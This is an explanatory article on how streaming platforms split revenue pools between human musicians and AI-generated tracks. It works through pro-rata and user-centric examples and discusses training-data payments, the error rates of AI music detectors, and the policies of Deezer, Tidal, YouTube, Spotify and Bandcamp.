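# Paying human creators and training-data contributors from revenue pools that also pay for AI output

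## How a shared revenue pool works and how AI output enters it

Music streaming services, stock-image libraries and similar platforms sell access to works made by other people and pay those people part of the income. Many do this through a revenue pool, a sum that the platform sets aside for its suppliers and divides among them by a fixed rule. A song's earnings then depend on how much it is used compared with everything else on the platform.

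Generative AI models trained on large collections of songs, pictures or text can produce new ones in seconds, and people upload the results to the platforms where human creators earn money. Synthetic output, meaning works that a model generated wholly or almost wholly, can be paid from the same pool as human works. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), fully AI-generated tracks now make up more than half of new uploads to the French streaming service, but only 1–3% of streams.

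### From subscription fees to a pool

A subscriber to a music service typically pays about $10 a month for unlimited listening. The platform keeps part of the fee and pays the rest to the music's suppliers. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) puts the suppliers' part at around 70%, or $7 of the $10. Spotify says it pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue, which comes from subscriptions and advertising. For 2025 it paid out $11 billion, or 70% of its revenue, according to TechRadar's *‘20 years ago, this industry was fighting for survival’*.

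About four-fifths of Spotify's royalties go to the owners of recordings and one-fifth to the owners of the underlying songs. These rightsholders then pay artists and songwriters under their individual contracts, so a musician on an old label deal and one who self-releases can earn very different amounts from the same number of plays. The usual unit for dividing the pool is a stream, which counts once someone has listened for at least 30 seconds. A stream has no fixed rate, because its value is the pool divided by the number of streams that month.

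Under the pro-rata rule, each supplier's share of the pool equals its share of all use on the platform. An artist with 1% of all streams in a country brings in 1% of the recording royalties that Spotify pays there. Apple Music and several other companies work the same way, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* notes. Under the user-centric rule, the platform takes its cut of each subscriber's fee and divides the rest among only the suppliers that subscriber used. In an example from ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*, if you played only Charli XCX for a month, she and her rightsholders would receive roughly two-thirds of your subscription.

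The pro-rata and user-centric rules pay artists differently when some people listen much more than others. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) gives an example with two users who each pay one unit of money. One plays artist 1 ten times and artist 2 twenty times, and the other plays artist 3 seventy times. Pro-rata gives the artists 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 units, while user-centric gives them 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Under pro-rata, artist 3 receives more than her only listener paid, and the difference comes from the user who never played her.

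### Four subscribers and $28

This example adds a synthetic catalogue to a very small platform. Four subscribers pay $10 each, the platform keeps 30%, and the remaining $28 is the pool. Ana and Ben are human musicians who, for simplicity, own all their rights.

| | Ana | Ben | Synthetic catalogue | All plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Subscriber 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
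| Subscriber 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Subscriber 4 | 0 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total plays | 150 | 210 | 240 | 600 |
| Share of plays | 25% | 35% | 40% | 100% |
| Pro-rata payment | $7.00 | $9.80 | $11.20 | $28.00 |

Each play is worth $28 divided by 600, or just under 4.7 cents. If the 240 synthetic plays were removed and nothing else changed, the same $28 would cover 360 plays at almost 7.8 cents each. Ana would then get $11.67 and Ben $16.33.

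Dilution is the fall in what human suppliers earn per use when more works share a fixed pool. Ana's income dropped by $4.67 even though nobody who liked her music stopped playing it.

Much of the effect comes from subscriber 4, who put $7 into the pool like everyone else but accounts for half of all plays and so decides where $14 goes. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, lists this cross-subsidy from light to heavy listeners among the standard complaints about pro-rata. It matters more when the pool also pays for AI output, because a flat fee makes an extra play free to the listener. A German study discussed in Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates series part 2* found people less willing to pay for AI music than for human music. Under a flat fee, that reluctance has no effect on the split, because a track earns 4.7 cents whenever it plays in the background,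 even if the listener would never have bought it.

Dilution predates AI music. In 2022, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) attributed it to many more human musicians joining while subscription prices stayed flat. Its *Music and streaming final report* found that the number of artists with streams in the UK rose from about 200,000 in 2014 to about 400,000 in 2020, and that 12 million streams a year earned an artist only around £12,000.

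The share of a revenue pool that goes to AI tracks depends on how often they are played, and a track that nobody plays earns nothing. Public argument often focuses on the number of uploads instead. In NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), the entertainment lawyer Krystle Delgado points out that AI and human music draw on "the same pool" and expects the sheer quantity of AI tracks to drown out the rest. Huge numbers of barely played tracks can add up. Spotify found that tens of millions of tracks had between 1 and 1,000 streams a year, earning an average of three cents a month each and $40 million a year together. That total was less than half a percent of the more than $10 billion that Spotify paid out in 2024. Since April 2024, Spotify has excluded tracks with under 1,000 annual streams from the recording pool.

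By the same measure, the 40% share in the example is far above anything Deezer reports. It is meant to make the arithmetic easy to see, not to serve as a forecast. Not every platform still treats plays of AI tracks like any others. On 4 December 2026, YouTube said it was excluding fully AI tracks from payouts from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. Boles (2026), in *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge*, reports that Suno, the best-known AI music generator, endorsed the change three days later.

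### Usage payments and training payments

Ana and Ben can claim a usage payment from the pool because people played their songs. They may also have a claim to a training payment, because the model behind the synthetic catalogue learned from their recordings. A training payment is money paid for the use of a work to train a model, whether or not anyone played that work on the platform.

The model was also trained on Cleo's large archive of recordings, but she sells nothing in the pool. All three are contributors, the people or bodies whose works trained the model. Cleo gets nothing under either the pro-rata or the user-centric rule, because both divide money by plays and she has none. Any income she gets from the 240 synthetic plays has to come from a training payment.

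Cleo's position may become common. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace where customers either buy creators' content or prompt an AI trained on it. When the platform has to pay for training data, the lower-quality creator in the model loses all her sales and stays only as a supplier of data. The result is theoretical and covers two creators and one platform, so it doesn't establish how often this will happen, but it shows why someone might rationally end up in Cleo's position.

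A streaming service can settle Ana's usage claim almost completely from its logs, which record who played what. For song rights, the plays are still known, but identifying who owns them is harder because several writers may own fractions of one song and a third party has to match plays to owners. The CMA found that unclaimed UK royalties came to less than 2% of what PRS for Music, which collects for songwriters and publishers, distributed each year.

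Cleo's contribution to the model can't be counted the way plays can. A log can show that the synthetic catalogue had 240 plays and so earned $11.20, but it doesn't record whether the model used her archive. Measuring her contribution requires estimating how the model's output, or the revenue from it, would have differed without her recordings. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats user demand as observable in a platform's logs and a catalogue's contribution to a model as counterfactual, estimated by data attribution methods that give noisy results.

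Even with perfect information, credit can be hard to divide. Zhang and colleagues also assume that contributions don't simply add up, since two creators with similar styles contribute less together than two with distinct ones. If Cleo sounds much like Ana, the model might do nearly as well if it lost either one's music but noticeably worse if it lost both, so it is unclear how much credit Cleo should get. The information is also usually far from perfect, because AI companies often don't disclose what they trained on. Suno has acknowledged in court filings, quoted by NPR, that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. A great many people are therefore in Cleo's position, with no measure of how much they contributed.

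Some schemes mix payment for training with payment for use. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for music authors, introduced a licence for generative AI in 2024. According to GEMA's *Two components*, one part of the licence gives rightsholders 30% of an AI provider's net income, with a minimum royalty for providers that earn little. The other part applies when someone later uses the AI-generated music, for instance on a streaming platform or as background music in a shop. This second payment depends on what happens to the music after release, but authors receive it because their works went into the model, so it is better to think of it as a training payment whose size depends on use. Play counts can help set the total but can't determine how to divide it among Ana, Ben and Cleo.

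Payments for training data don't have to come out of the $28 either. Shutterstock, a stock-image company, licenses its collection to AI developers and shares revenue with creators through its Contributor Fund. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) cites this arrangement as a model of pay-to-train compensation. The money comes from the AI developers rather than from the people who buy images from the library.

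### Three ways AI output costs human creators money

**Real listening inside the pool.** Subscriber 4 enjoys the synthetic catalogue and plays it 240 times. Ana and Ben together receive $16.80 instead of $28, and how they share the $11.20 loss depends on what subscriber 4 would otherwise have done. If the 240 plays are additional listening, the loss is entirely dilution, and Ana loses $4.67 and Ben $6.53. If subscriber 4 would instead have played Ben 240 more times, Ben would have had 450 of the 600 plays and received $21.00, while Ana would have received $7.00, the same as she gets now. Ben therefore bears the whole loss. This is displacement, the loss of a creator's own plays or sales because customers choose AI output. The log is the same in both cases because it contains only the plays that happened.

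**Fake listening inside the pool.** The payments in the table would be the same if subscriber 4 were a bot that the platform had failed to catch. Fake plays dilute the pool without drawing any listeners away from Ben. Deezer identified up to 85% of streams on fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, and removed those streams from the pool. The real audience for AI-generated tracks on Deezer is therefore small, although Deezer also limits it by keeping them out of its recommendations.

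If subscriber 4 cancels and pays for an AI music generator instead, the pool shrinks to $21. Ana and Ben have 150 plays each and get $10.50 each. Both earn less than they would without any AI, and Ben earns much less because he loses a listener as well as a share of the fee.

Ana and Ben also each earn more after the cancellation than when subscriber 4 stays. Subscriber 4 adds $7 to the pool but directs $11.20 to the synthetic catalogue, which leaves the two musicians with $4.20 less between them. That result depends on how heavily subscriber 4 listens. With 80 synthetic plays and 20 of Ben's, the synthetic catalogue would take only $5.60, and Ana and Ben would together have $22.40, more than the $21 they would share after a cancellation. If subscriber 4 instead keeps the subscription but does all the AI listening elsewhere, the pool stays at $28, and Ana and Ben again receive $11.67 and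 $16.33.

The services that might draw customers away are already sizeable. Suno had passed two million paid subscribers by February 2026, according to NPR, and Zhang and colleagues cite $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation* that investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June. These figures don't measure how many customers gave up a streaming subscription, and many may be musicians who use Suno as a tool and still pay for Spotify. The loss is easier to see on a stock-image site. Luo and colleagues point to Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, where a photographer who depends on individual sales loses a sale each time a customer prompts a generator instead of buying their picture.

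## Detecting AI output and deciding what it may earn

A platform has to detect AI output before it can pay for it differently. The amount of AI output depends on whether you count uploads, plays, or only the plays that earn money.

### Uploads, plays and paid plays

Deezer publishes the most complete figures because it has run its own detector since January 2025. About 10% of daily uploads were AI-generated that month. The share rose to 18% in April 2025, 34% in November and 44% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By June 2026, Deezer was receiving about 90,000 AI tracks a day. These made up more than half of uploads on the month's peak days, but the share may have been a little lower on ordinary days.

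AI tracks account for a much smaller share of plays, and a still smaller share of paid plays. If 85% of the 1–3% of streams that Deezer attributes to AI tracks were fraudulent and unpaid, genuine plays of AI tracks made up 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Because 8% of streams across the whole catalogue were unpaid for the same reason, dividing by 0.92 gives AI tracks' share of paid plays, about 0.16–0.49%. In a pro-rata pool, human suppliers lose that percentage of their income.

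This estimate could be too low. "Up to 85%" is a maximum, and if only half of the AI streams were fraudulent, the range would be about 0.5–1.6%. The calculation also applies a 2025 fraud rate to a 2026 share of plays and counts any AI track the detector missed as human.

The bigger problem is that the result may not hold on other services. Deezer attributes the low share of plays to excluding AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer listeners mostly have to look for AI tracks to hear them. The same tracks could get many more plays on a service that included them in its automatic playlists.

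Figures from Apple Music suggest that weak demand is part of the explanation too. In an April interview covered in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, Apple Music's Oliver Schusser said more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were entirely AI-made but accounted for less than 0.5% of usage. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) describes the consumption figures disclosed by Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify as largely similar. By then Spotify was also holding many AI tracks back from recommendations, so the similar figures don't show how much people would listen to AI tracks without such limits.

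At Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, 43% of the tracks delivered over 90 days in autumn 2026 were wholly AI-generated. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that the share passed 60% on 6 November. About 27 million tracks on Tidal carry an AI tag. *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) notes that 96% of them had no streams in the previous three months, which leaves about a million that were played by people or bots.

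AI music also seems to reach many people in small amounts. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Of the streaming users surveyed, 74% thought they had none. This doesn't contradict the other figures, since one AI track in a library of several hundred songs is compatible with a play share below 1%.

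There is less evidence outside dedicated music services. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, said that low-effort AI music "was pulling market share and money away from human artists". But he also said the financial effect on artists so far wasn't significant, and he declined to say how much AI music YouTube carries (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pays e-book authors from a monthly fund according to pages read, but there seems to be no public figure for how many of those pages are in AI-written books.

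### A forecast of much larger losses

CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or up to €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it next to its own data. It describes the figure as creators' revenue at risk from AI in general, but The Next Web presents it as $4 billion a year lost to AI-music fraud.

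The forecast is hard to reconcile with current play counts, at least if the loss is meant to come through streaming pools. In a fixed pro-rata pool, the percentage of revenue that human suppliers lose equals AI's share of paid plays. A 25% loss would therefore require AI tracks to have 25% of paid plays, about fifty times the top of the range estimated for Deezer.

Record companies' accounts don't show such a loss either. Huxiu's *音乐三巨头秀“肌肉”，AI将是新杠杆* (2026) reports that streaming revenue at Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest labels, returned to double-digit growth in the first half of 2026, with no clear damage from AI.

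But the labels' results are a poor proxy for what an individual creator earns. According to the same article, old songs are taking a growing share of listening, and listening to Michael Jackson's catalogue more than quadrupled after a film about him came out. A label that owns such a catalogue can do well while a new songwriter does badly. Creators also earn money outside streaming pools. If a company generates a jingle instead of commissioning one, the composer loses a fee, and the loss doesn't appear in streaming data. A loss of a quarter by 2028 would therefore need either a very sharp rise in AI listening or large losses that these figures don't cover.

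### How detectors work and how often they fail

Generative models leave small artifacts in the audio they produce. People usually can't hear these artifacts, but software can detect them, and they rarely occur in real recordings. Each model leaves different artifacts, so Deezer's tool can often identify the generator as well as flag the track. YouTube uses its own detector, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks. A watermark is a signal that a generator's maker embeds in its output, so this method doesn't work for generators whose makers don't add one.

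Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Suppose 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks arrive in a day, close to Deezer's actual intake. The detector would miss about 180 AI tracks (90,000 × 0.002) and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human ones (90,000 × 0.0001). Nearly every flag would be correct, but over a year the wrong ones could add up to almost 3,300 human tracks.

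To reduce errors further, Deezer tags whole albums instead of single tracks. This presumably helps because the software has more audio to analyze, but when an album mixes AI and human recordings, a single tag doesn't show which are which.

Checking an existing catalogue can produce many more wrong flags than checking one day's uploads. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French research institute. Ircam Amplify's chief executive puts the detector's false-positive rate below 0.02%, according to Boles. Tidal has tagged 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of its catalogue, which leaves about 400 million untagged. If Tidal ran the detector on its whole catalogue and the true rate were just under 0.02%, up to about 80,000 of the tagged tracks would be human-made. That is only 0.3% of them, but a deleted or unpaid album is a serious loss to the person who made it.

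Error rates like these count every track equally, but a revenue pool pays by plays, so payment depends on the share of plays a detector gets wrong. The 180 missed tracks in the example would earn almost nothing if they were typical AI uploads, which hardly anyone plays. But if they included the few AI tracks with a large audience, a detector that caught 99.8% of AI uploads could still miss the ones that earn most of the money.

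A leaked report from one of the three major record companies suggests that this concern is realistic. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation that found AI tracks with millions of plays and no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The same release could be labelled on one service but not on another. The record company's report rated Deezer the most consistent, but Deezer acknowledged that uploaders can get past its detector with tools that strip the artifacts from a file. Deezer expected a later update to catch the flagged tracks.

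An average error rate is therefore a weak guide to whether a determined uploader can evade detection. Someone with a million plays at stake, unlike someone who uploads a song for fun, has a good reason to keep altering the file until it passes. Paying AI tracks less also strengthens the incentive to disguise them, so a detector that works well when used only for labeling may do worse once payments depend on it.

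New generators are also harder to detect. Deezer says it can add almost any similar tool once it has examples of the output, and that its system is getting better at recognising AI music without them. There could still be a delay between a generator's release and reliable detection of its output. Detection would be easier if one company's products accounted for most AI music, and Tidal attributes 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno. But that figure covers only the tracks its detector found, so it would exclude output from any generator the detector couldn't recognise.

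### Works made partly with AI

These error rates are all for wholly AI-generated music, but much of the difficulty comes from music made only partly with AI. A singer might write the melody and lyrics, generate the backing in Suno and record her own vocals over it. Another musician might use AI only to clean up a noisy recording.

Most services avoid the problem by acting only on wholly AI-generated work. Tidal's *AI Policy* of July 2026 applied only to wholly AI-generated music. The company cited the limits of detection and the risk of false positives, and said it would extend the rules to "substantially" AI-generated music as detection improved. Its December ban still exempts AI-assisted tracks. YouTube makes the same distinction.

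Bandcamp, where fans mainly buy music directly from artists, is stricter and bans music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) notes that people in music disagree about where using a tool ends and full automation begins. A rule about substantial use covers more of what people object to, but a detector that looks for artifacts can't identify who wrote the tune, and someone has to decide how much AI use is substantial.

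A rule that covers only wholly AI-generated songs is easier to apply but also easier to get around. Someone with a thousand generated songs could add a few seconds of recorded guitar to each and argue that a human took part. How well that would work depends on whether the platform looks at the finished audio or asks for evidence of how each song was made.

Disclosure can describe mixed works in more detail than a detector can. Apple Music has separate AI tags for audio, composition, artwork and video, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026). Spotify's AI credits let creators disclose AI help with lyrics, vocals or instruments. But these systems depend on honesty. They can work reasonably well for informing listeners, since an honest musician loses little by disclosing. If disclosure also determined payment, honest musicians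 would give up money that less honest ones would keep. Apple checks what it receives with in-house detection, which helps with fully generated audio but less with elements such as AI-written lyrics.

Spotify's AI Persona badge marks artist profiles that don't represent a real person. Schmahl, writing for Gearnews, contrasts it with "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", two voluntary labels that describe the recording itself, which the recording industry's trade bodies IFPI and RIAA agreed on in July 2026. A real person who generates all of her music with AI could avoid Spotify's badge, while a fictional performer could get it however much human work went into the songs. The badge would therefore be an odd basis for deciding who gets paid, though it may be a sensible answer to listeners who feel deceived.

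### Labels and appeals

Listeners mostly can't recognise AI music unaided. In a 2025 survey by Ipsos for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. In the 2026 edition, which Wendel reports, 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods.

Wanting AI music labelled is a weaker preference than wanting to avoid it. In the same survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, and 61% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that hides AI music from search results. Use of the switch should be better evidence than the survey, because it will show what subscribers do when they can avoid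 AI music with one click.

An AI label changes how the pool is divided only if it changes what people play. If subscriber 4 saw the label on the synthetic catalogue and kept listening, the catalogue would still earn $11.20. A mistaken label may also do less damage than a mistaken payment decision, though a mislabelled musician could lose listeners and reputation.

Appeals matter more as the penalty grows. Tidal's July rules told musicians to contact its support team, which might look at information about how they made the track. Boles found no appeals process in any of the reports about the December ban, although a ban is a harsher penalty. Spotify notifies artists when its reviewers apply the AI Persona badge and lets them appeal. However, PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September* reports that the company hasn't published the criteria or said how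 long an appeal takes.

Late corrections are awkward in a pool because the money one supplier lost has already gone to the others. Suppose the platform in the worked example pays nothing for AI tracks and wrongly flags Ana. Only Ben's plays would count, so he would get the whole $28. If Ana won her appeal two months later, the platform would owe her $11.67 and would have to recover it from Ben or use other funds. It could avoid this by holding the disputed money until the appeal ended, which is one reason to set a deadline for appeals.

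### The options and who uses them

*Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), by the US law firm Venable, argues that platforms may need to separate the right to distribute music from the right to earn money from it. Anyone could still upload a track, but it wouldn't automatically qualify for royalties or recommendations. Platforms have settled on quite different combinations of these rights. The table applies the main combinations to Ana, Ben and the synthetic catalogue, assuming that detection works perfectly and subscriber 4 stays.

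| Treatment of AI tracks | Ana | Ben | Synthetic catalogue | Users in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | $7.00 | $9.80 | $11.20 | SoundCloud, Spotify |
| No recommendations (if half the synthetic plays disappear) | $8.75 | $12.25 | $7.00 | Deezer, Spotify for AI Personas |
| Half weight | $8.75 | $12.25 | $7.00 | No major music service known |
| Separate pool | $11.67 | $16.33 | Paid from other money | YouTube, in part |
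| No pay | $11.67 | $16.33 | $0 | Tidal from July to December |
| Ban | $11.67 | $16.33 | $0 | Bandcamp, Tidal from 9 December |

**Equal pay.** SoundCloud doesn't tag AI tracks or cut their royalties, according to The Fader. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Spotify removes spam and unauthorised voice clones but pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of AI music. Spotify's minimum-play threshold applies to both human and AI tracks.

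Deezer still pays for genuine plays of AI tracks and says that ending those payments is possible but would need careful consideration. Spotify leaves AI Personas out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default, unless a listener shows active interest, for instance by following the artist.

The effect on payments depends on what people hear instead. Suppose half of subscriber 4's 240 synthetic plays came from recommendations. If those 120 plays disappeared, 480 plays would remain and the payments would be those in the table. If the platform replaced them with 120 extra plays of Ben, he would have 330 of 600 plays and earn $15.40, while Ana would be back at $7.00. Excluding AI tracks therefore helps whichever human musicians the algorithm recommends in their place, without anyone having to decide openly who should benefit.

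**Reduced weight.** The platform could count each AI play as a fraction of a human play. At half weight, the 240 synthetic plays count as 120. Adding Ana's 150 plays and Ben's 210 brings the total to 480, so the synthetic catalogue gets 120/480 of $28, or $7.00. Ana gets $8.75 and Ben gets $12.25. In general, if human works have H plays, AI works have S plays and the weight is w, the AI share of the pool is wS/(H + wS).

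Giving AI plays half weight cuts the synthetic catalogue's payment by 37.5%, from $11.20 to $7.00, rather than by half, because it also reduces the total used to calculate everyone's share. Halving the payment to $5.60 would require a weight of 0.375. At half weight, though, each AI play earns exactly half as much as a human play, 2.9 cents against 5.8.

Creators lose less money from detection mistakes when AI tracks get reduced weight instead of no pay. If a platform using half weight wrongly flagged Ana, her 150 plays would count as 75 and she would get $5.19 instead of $8.75. If it paid nothing for AI tracks, the same mistake would leave her with nothing instead of $11.67. A platform that doubts its detector, or wants to extend its rules to partly AI-made works, has good reason to prefer the smaller penalty.

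Choosing the weight is difficult. It could be based on how much listeners value AI music compared with human music. Listeners are less willing to pay for AI music, which would suggest a weight below one, but the German study discussed by Wolters Kluwer also found that listeners to electronic music were largely indifferent to who or what had made it. A weight that suited one genre would then be wrong for another. Any single weight is probably more a compromise between suppliers than a measurement of value.

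Wolters Kluwer also raises the idea of a minimum share of human-made works on music services, modelled on an EU rule requiring at least 30% European works on video streaming services. The EU rule covers what a catalogue contains and promotes, so a similar rule for music wouldn't directly change payments. A platform could instead reserve part of the revenue pool for human works. Reserving 30% would change nothing in the example, where human musicians already receive 60%, while reserving 75% would give the same result as half weight. Unlike a fixed weight, a reserved share limits human musicians' total loss even if AI listening grows quickly, but it needs a detector just as much.

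YouTube excludes fully AI-generated music from subscription revenue, so these tracks don't dilute other creators' share of that money, but they can still earn from advertising. In *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026), Diab says YouTube is reluctant to ban a whole category because it has long been a home for user uploads.

An AI product with its own price would separate the money more fully. Spotify plans to launch a tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027 and is considering charging $4–5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Artists who opt in will earn royalties from the covers and remixes, as Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports. A remix starts from a known song, so it's much clearer whom to pay than for a track a model generated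 from scratch.

If subscriber 4 had to buy a $5 add-on to hear the synthetic catalogue and the platform kept its usual 30%, the catalogue would get $3.50 while Ana and Ben shared the original $28. If subscriber 4 refused to buy it, the platform would learn that the 240 plays were worth less than $5 to them, which it can't learn from play counts. Under equal pay, those same plays take $11.20 out of the shared pool.

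**No pay and bans.** Tidal stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music on 15 July 2026. It said its priority was to direct royalties to original works made by people, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Four months later it announced a ban, because labelling the music and withholding royalties hadn't been enough. It expects to remove about 29 million songs.

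AI tracks were still 43% of deliveries in the 90 days before the ban's announcement, all of which fell after the royalties ended in July. Uploaders commonly use a distributor to send the same track to many services at once, so losing royalties from one small service hardly changes what they can hope to earn.

The ban also seems unlikely to do much for human musicians' pay, since the tracks were already earning nothing and, by Tidal's own figures, 96% of them had no recent plays. The stronger reasons for a ban are less clutter in search results, lower storage costs and less impersonation. Tidal had already taken down more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names.

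It's not entirely clear which other services have a ban. The Fader says that Qobuz, a French high-fidelity service, bans fully AI-generated content, but Giella says the service labels such music and keeps it out of recommendations. Deezer deletes AI tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for six months.

A ban could cost human musicians money if subscribers cancel because of it. If subscriber 4 cancelled after losing the synthetic catalogue, Ana and Ben would get $10.50 each instead of $11.67 and $16.33. If a lighter listener cancelled instead, Ana and Ben could end up with less than if the platform had kept paying for AI tracks. Tidal takes little risk because so few of its subscribers play the tracks it is removing.

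### Should AI tracks earn the same?

The simplest argument for equal pay for AI music is that a subscriber chose to play it. Subscriber 4 paid the same $10 as everyone else and played the synthetic catalogue 240 times. Platforms don't pay a human musician less for writing a song in ten minutes or recording it at home instead of in a studio. If use determines pay for human musicians, platforms would need to explain why it shouldn't for AI music.

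A person may also have put real work into the track. A poet who uses Suno created Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer who reached the Billboard charts. Under a strict no-pay rule, someone like this poet could earn nothing from her own words because software sang them. YouTube partly addresses this problem by letting musicians who use AI to assist their work still earn from subscriptions.

One reply comes from *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper, which argues that AI tracks can earn the same revenue as human music at a fraction of the production cost, because a model can make in moments what might take a musician days or weeks. This seems incomplete as an argument about fairness, because pools have never paid for effort. It is stronger as an argument about supply. If another track costs almost nothing to make, it's worth uploading even when it will probably earn only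 a few cents, so people can keep uploading long after a human musician would have given up.

Another reply is that listeners often choose less deliberately than the argument assumes. The Duke paper cites the Velvet Sundown, a band that had more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify before its self-described creator revealed in July 2025 that it was wholly AI-generated. Listeners who didn't know this can't have been expressing a preference for AI music, though they may still have enjoyed the songs, and some would have kept listening had they known. Clear labels would address much of this objection without any change to payments, but background plays would still cost the listener nothing extra under a flat fee.

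Many musicians also object that the models learned from their recordings without permission or payment. That objection is serious, but refusing to pay for AI plays is a poor remedy. In the example, a no-pay rule takes $11.20 from the synthetic catalogue and gives $4.67 to Ana and $6.53 to Ben, in proportion to their plays. Those amounts don't depend on how much the model learned from either of them. Cleo still gets nothing, and the rule could even leave her worse off, because a training payment set as a percentage of what AI tracks earn would be zero.

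## Choosing between pro-rata, user-centric and mixed rules

If a platform pays for AI tracks, its rule for dividing the pool can matter as much as any special treatment of AI. In the worked example, switching from pro-rata to user-centric halves the synthetic catalogue's income, a bigger cut than counting each AI play at half weight. The switch also doesn't require an AI detector. But it raises the income of AI tracks if the people who play them don't use the service much.

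### The two formulas

Suppose a platform has m subscribers, and f dollars of each subscriber's fee go into the pool. In a notation close to that of Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, tᵢⱼ is the number of times subscriber j played supplier i, and Tⱼ is the total number of plays by subscriber j. Under pro-rata, supplier i receives

mf × (Σⱼ tᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σⱼ Tⱼ)

Under user-centric, supplier i receives

Σⱼ f × (tᵢⱼ ÷ Tⱼ)

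Pro-rata adds up everyone's plays and then divides once, while user-centric divides each subscriber's fee separately and then adds up the results. The user-centric formula doesn't work for a subscriber who played nothing, because it divides by Tⱼ, which is zero. CNM's *Music streaming* (2021), a study by France's national music centre, handles this by spreading that subscriber's fee equally over the other subscribers with the same type of plan.

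In the worked example, f is $7. Subscriber 1's $7 goes to Ana, subscriber 2's goes to Ben, and Ana and Ben split subscriber 3's equally. Subscriber 4 gave the synthetic catalogue 240 of their 300 plays, so it gets 80% of subscriber 4's $7, or $5.60, and Ben gets the other $1.40. In total, Ana gets $10.50, Ben $11.90 and the synthetic catalogue $5.60, compared with $7.00, $9.80 and $11.20 under pro-rata.

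Ana's income no longer depends on what subscriber 4 does. If the synthetic catalogue disappeared, she would still get $10.50, and Ben would get $17.50. Ben therefore bears the whole $5.60 loss, even if subscriber 4 plays him as often as before. A user-centric rule prevents musicians from losing income when a different audience plays AI tracks, but it doesn't protect them when their own listeners do.

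If subscriber 4 cancels, Ana and Ben together gain $4.20 under the pro-rata rule but lose $1.40 under the user-centric rule. They lose money under the user-centric rule because subscriber 4's fee covers everything subscriber 4 plays, and part of it goes to Ben.

### Heavy and light listeners

Now suppose subscriber 4 barely uses the service, playing the synthetic catalogue 16 times and Ben 4 times in a month. The other three subscribers listen as before.

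| | Pro-rata, 300 plays by subscriber 4 | User-centric, 300 plays | Pro-rata, 20 plays | User-centric, 20 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $7.00 | $10.50 | $13.13 | $10.50 |
| Ben | $9.80 | $11.90 | $13.47 | $11.90 |
| Synthetic catalogue | $11.20 | $5.60 | $1.40 | $5.60 |

The user-centric payments stay the same because 80% of subscriber 4's plays still go to the synthetic catalogue. Under pro-rata, the catalogue has only 16 of 320 plays and earns $1.40. Switching to user-centric would now cost Ana and Ben a combined $4.20. The catalogue would earn the same amount under both rules if subscriber 4 played 100 tracks, as each of the others does.

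Subtracting one formula from the other gives the general condition. If T̄ is the average number of plays per subscriber, supplier i's pro-rata payment exceeds its user-centric payment by

Σⱼ f × (Tⱼ ÷ T̄ − 1) × (tᵢⱼ ÷ Tⱼ)

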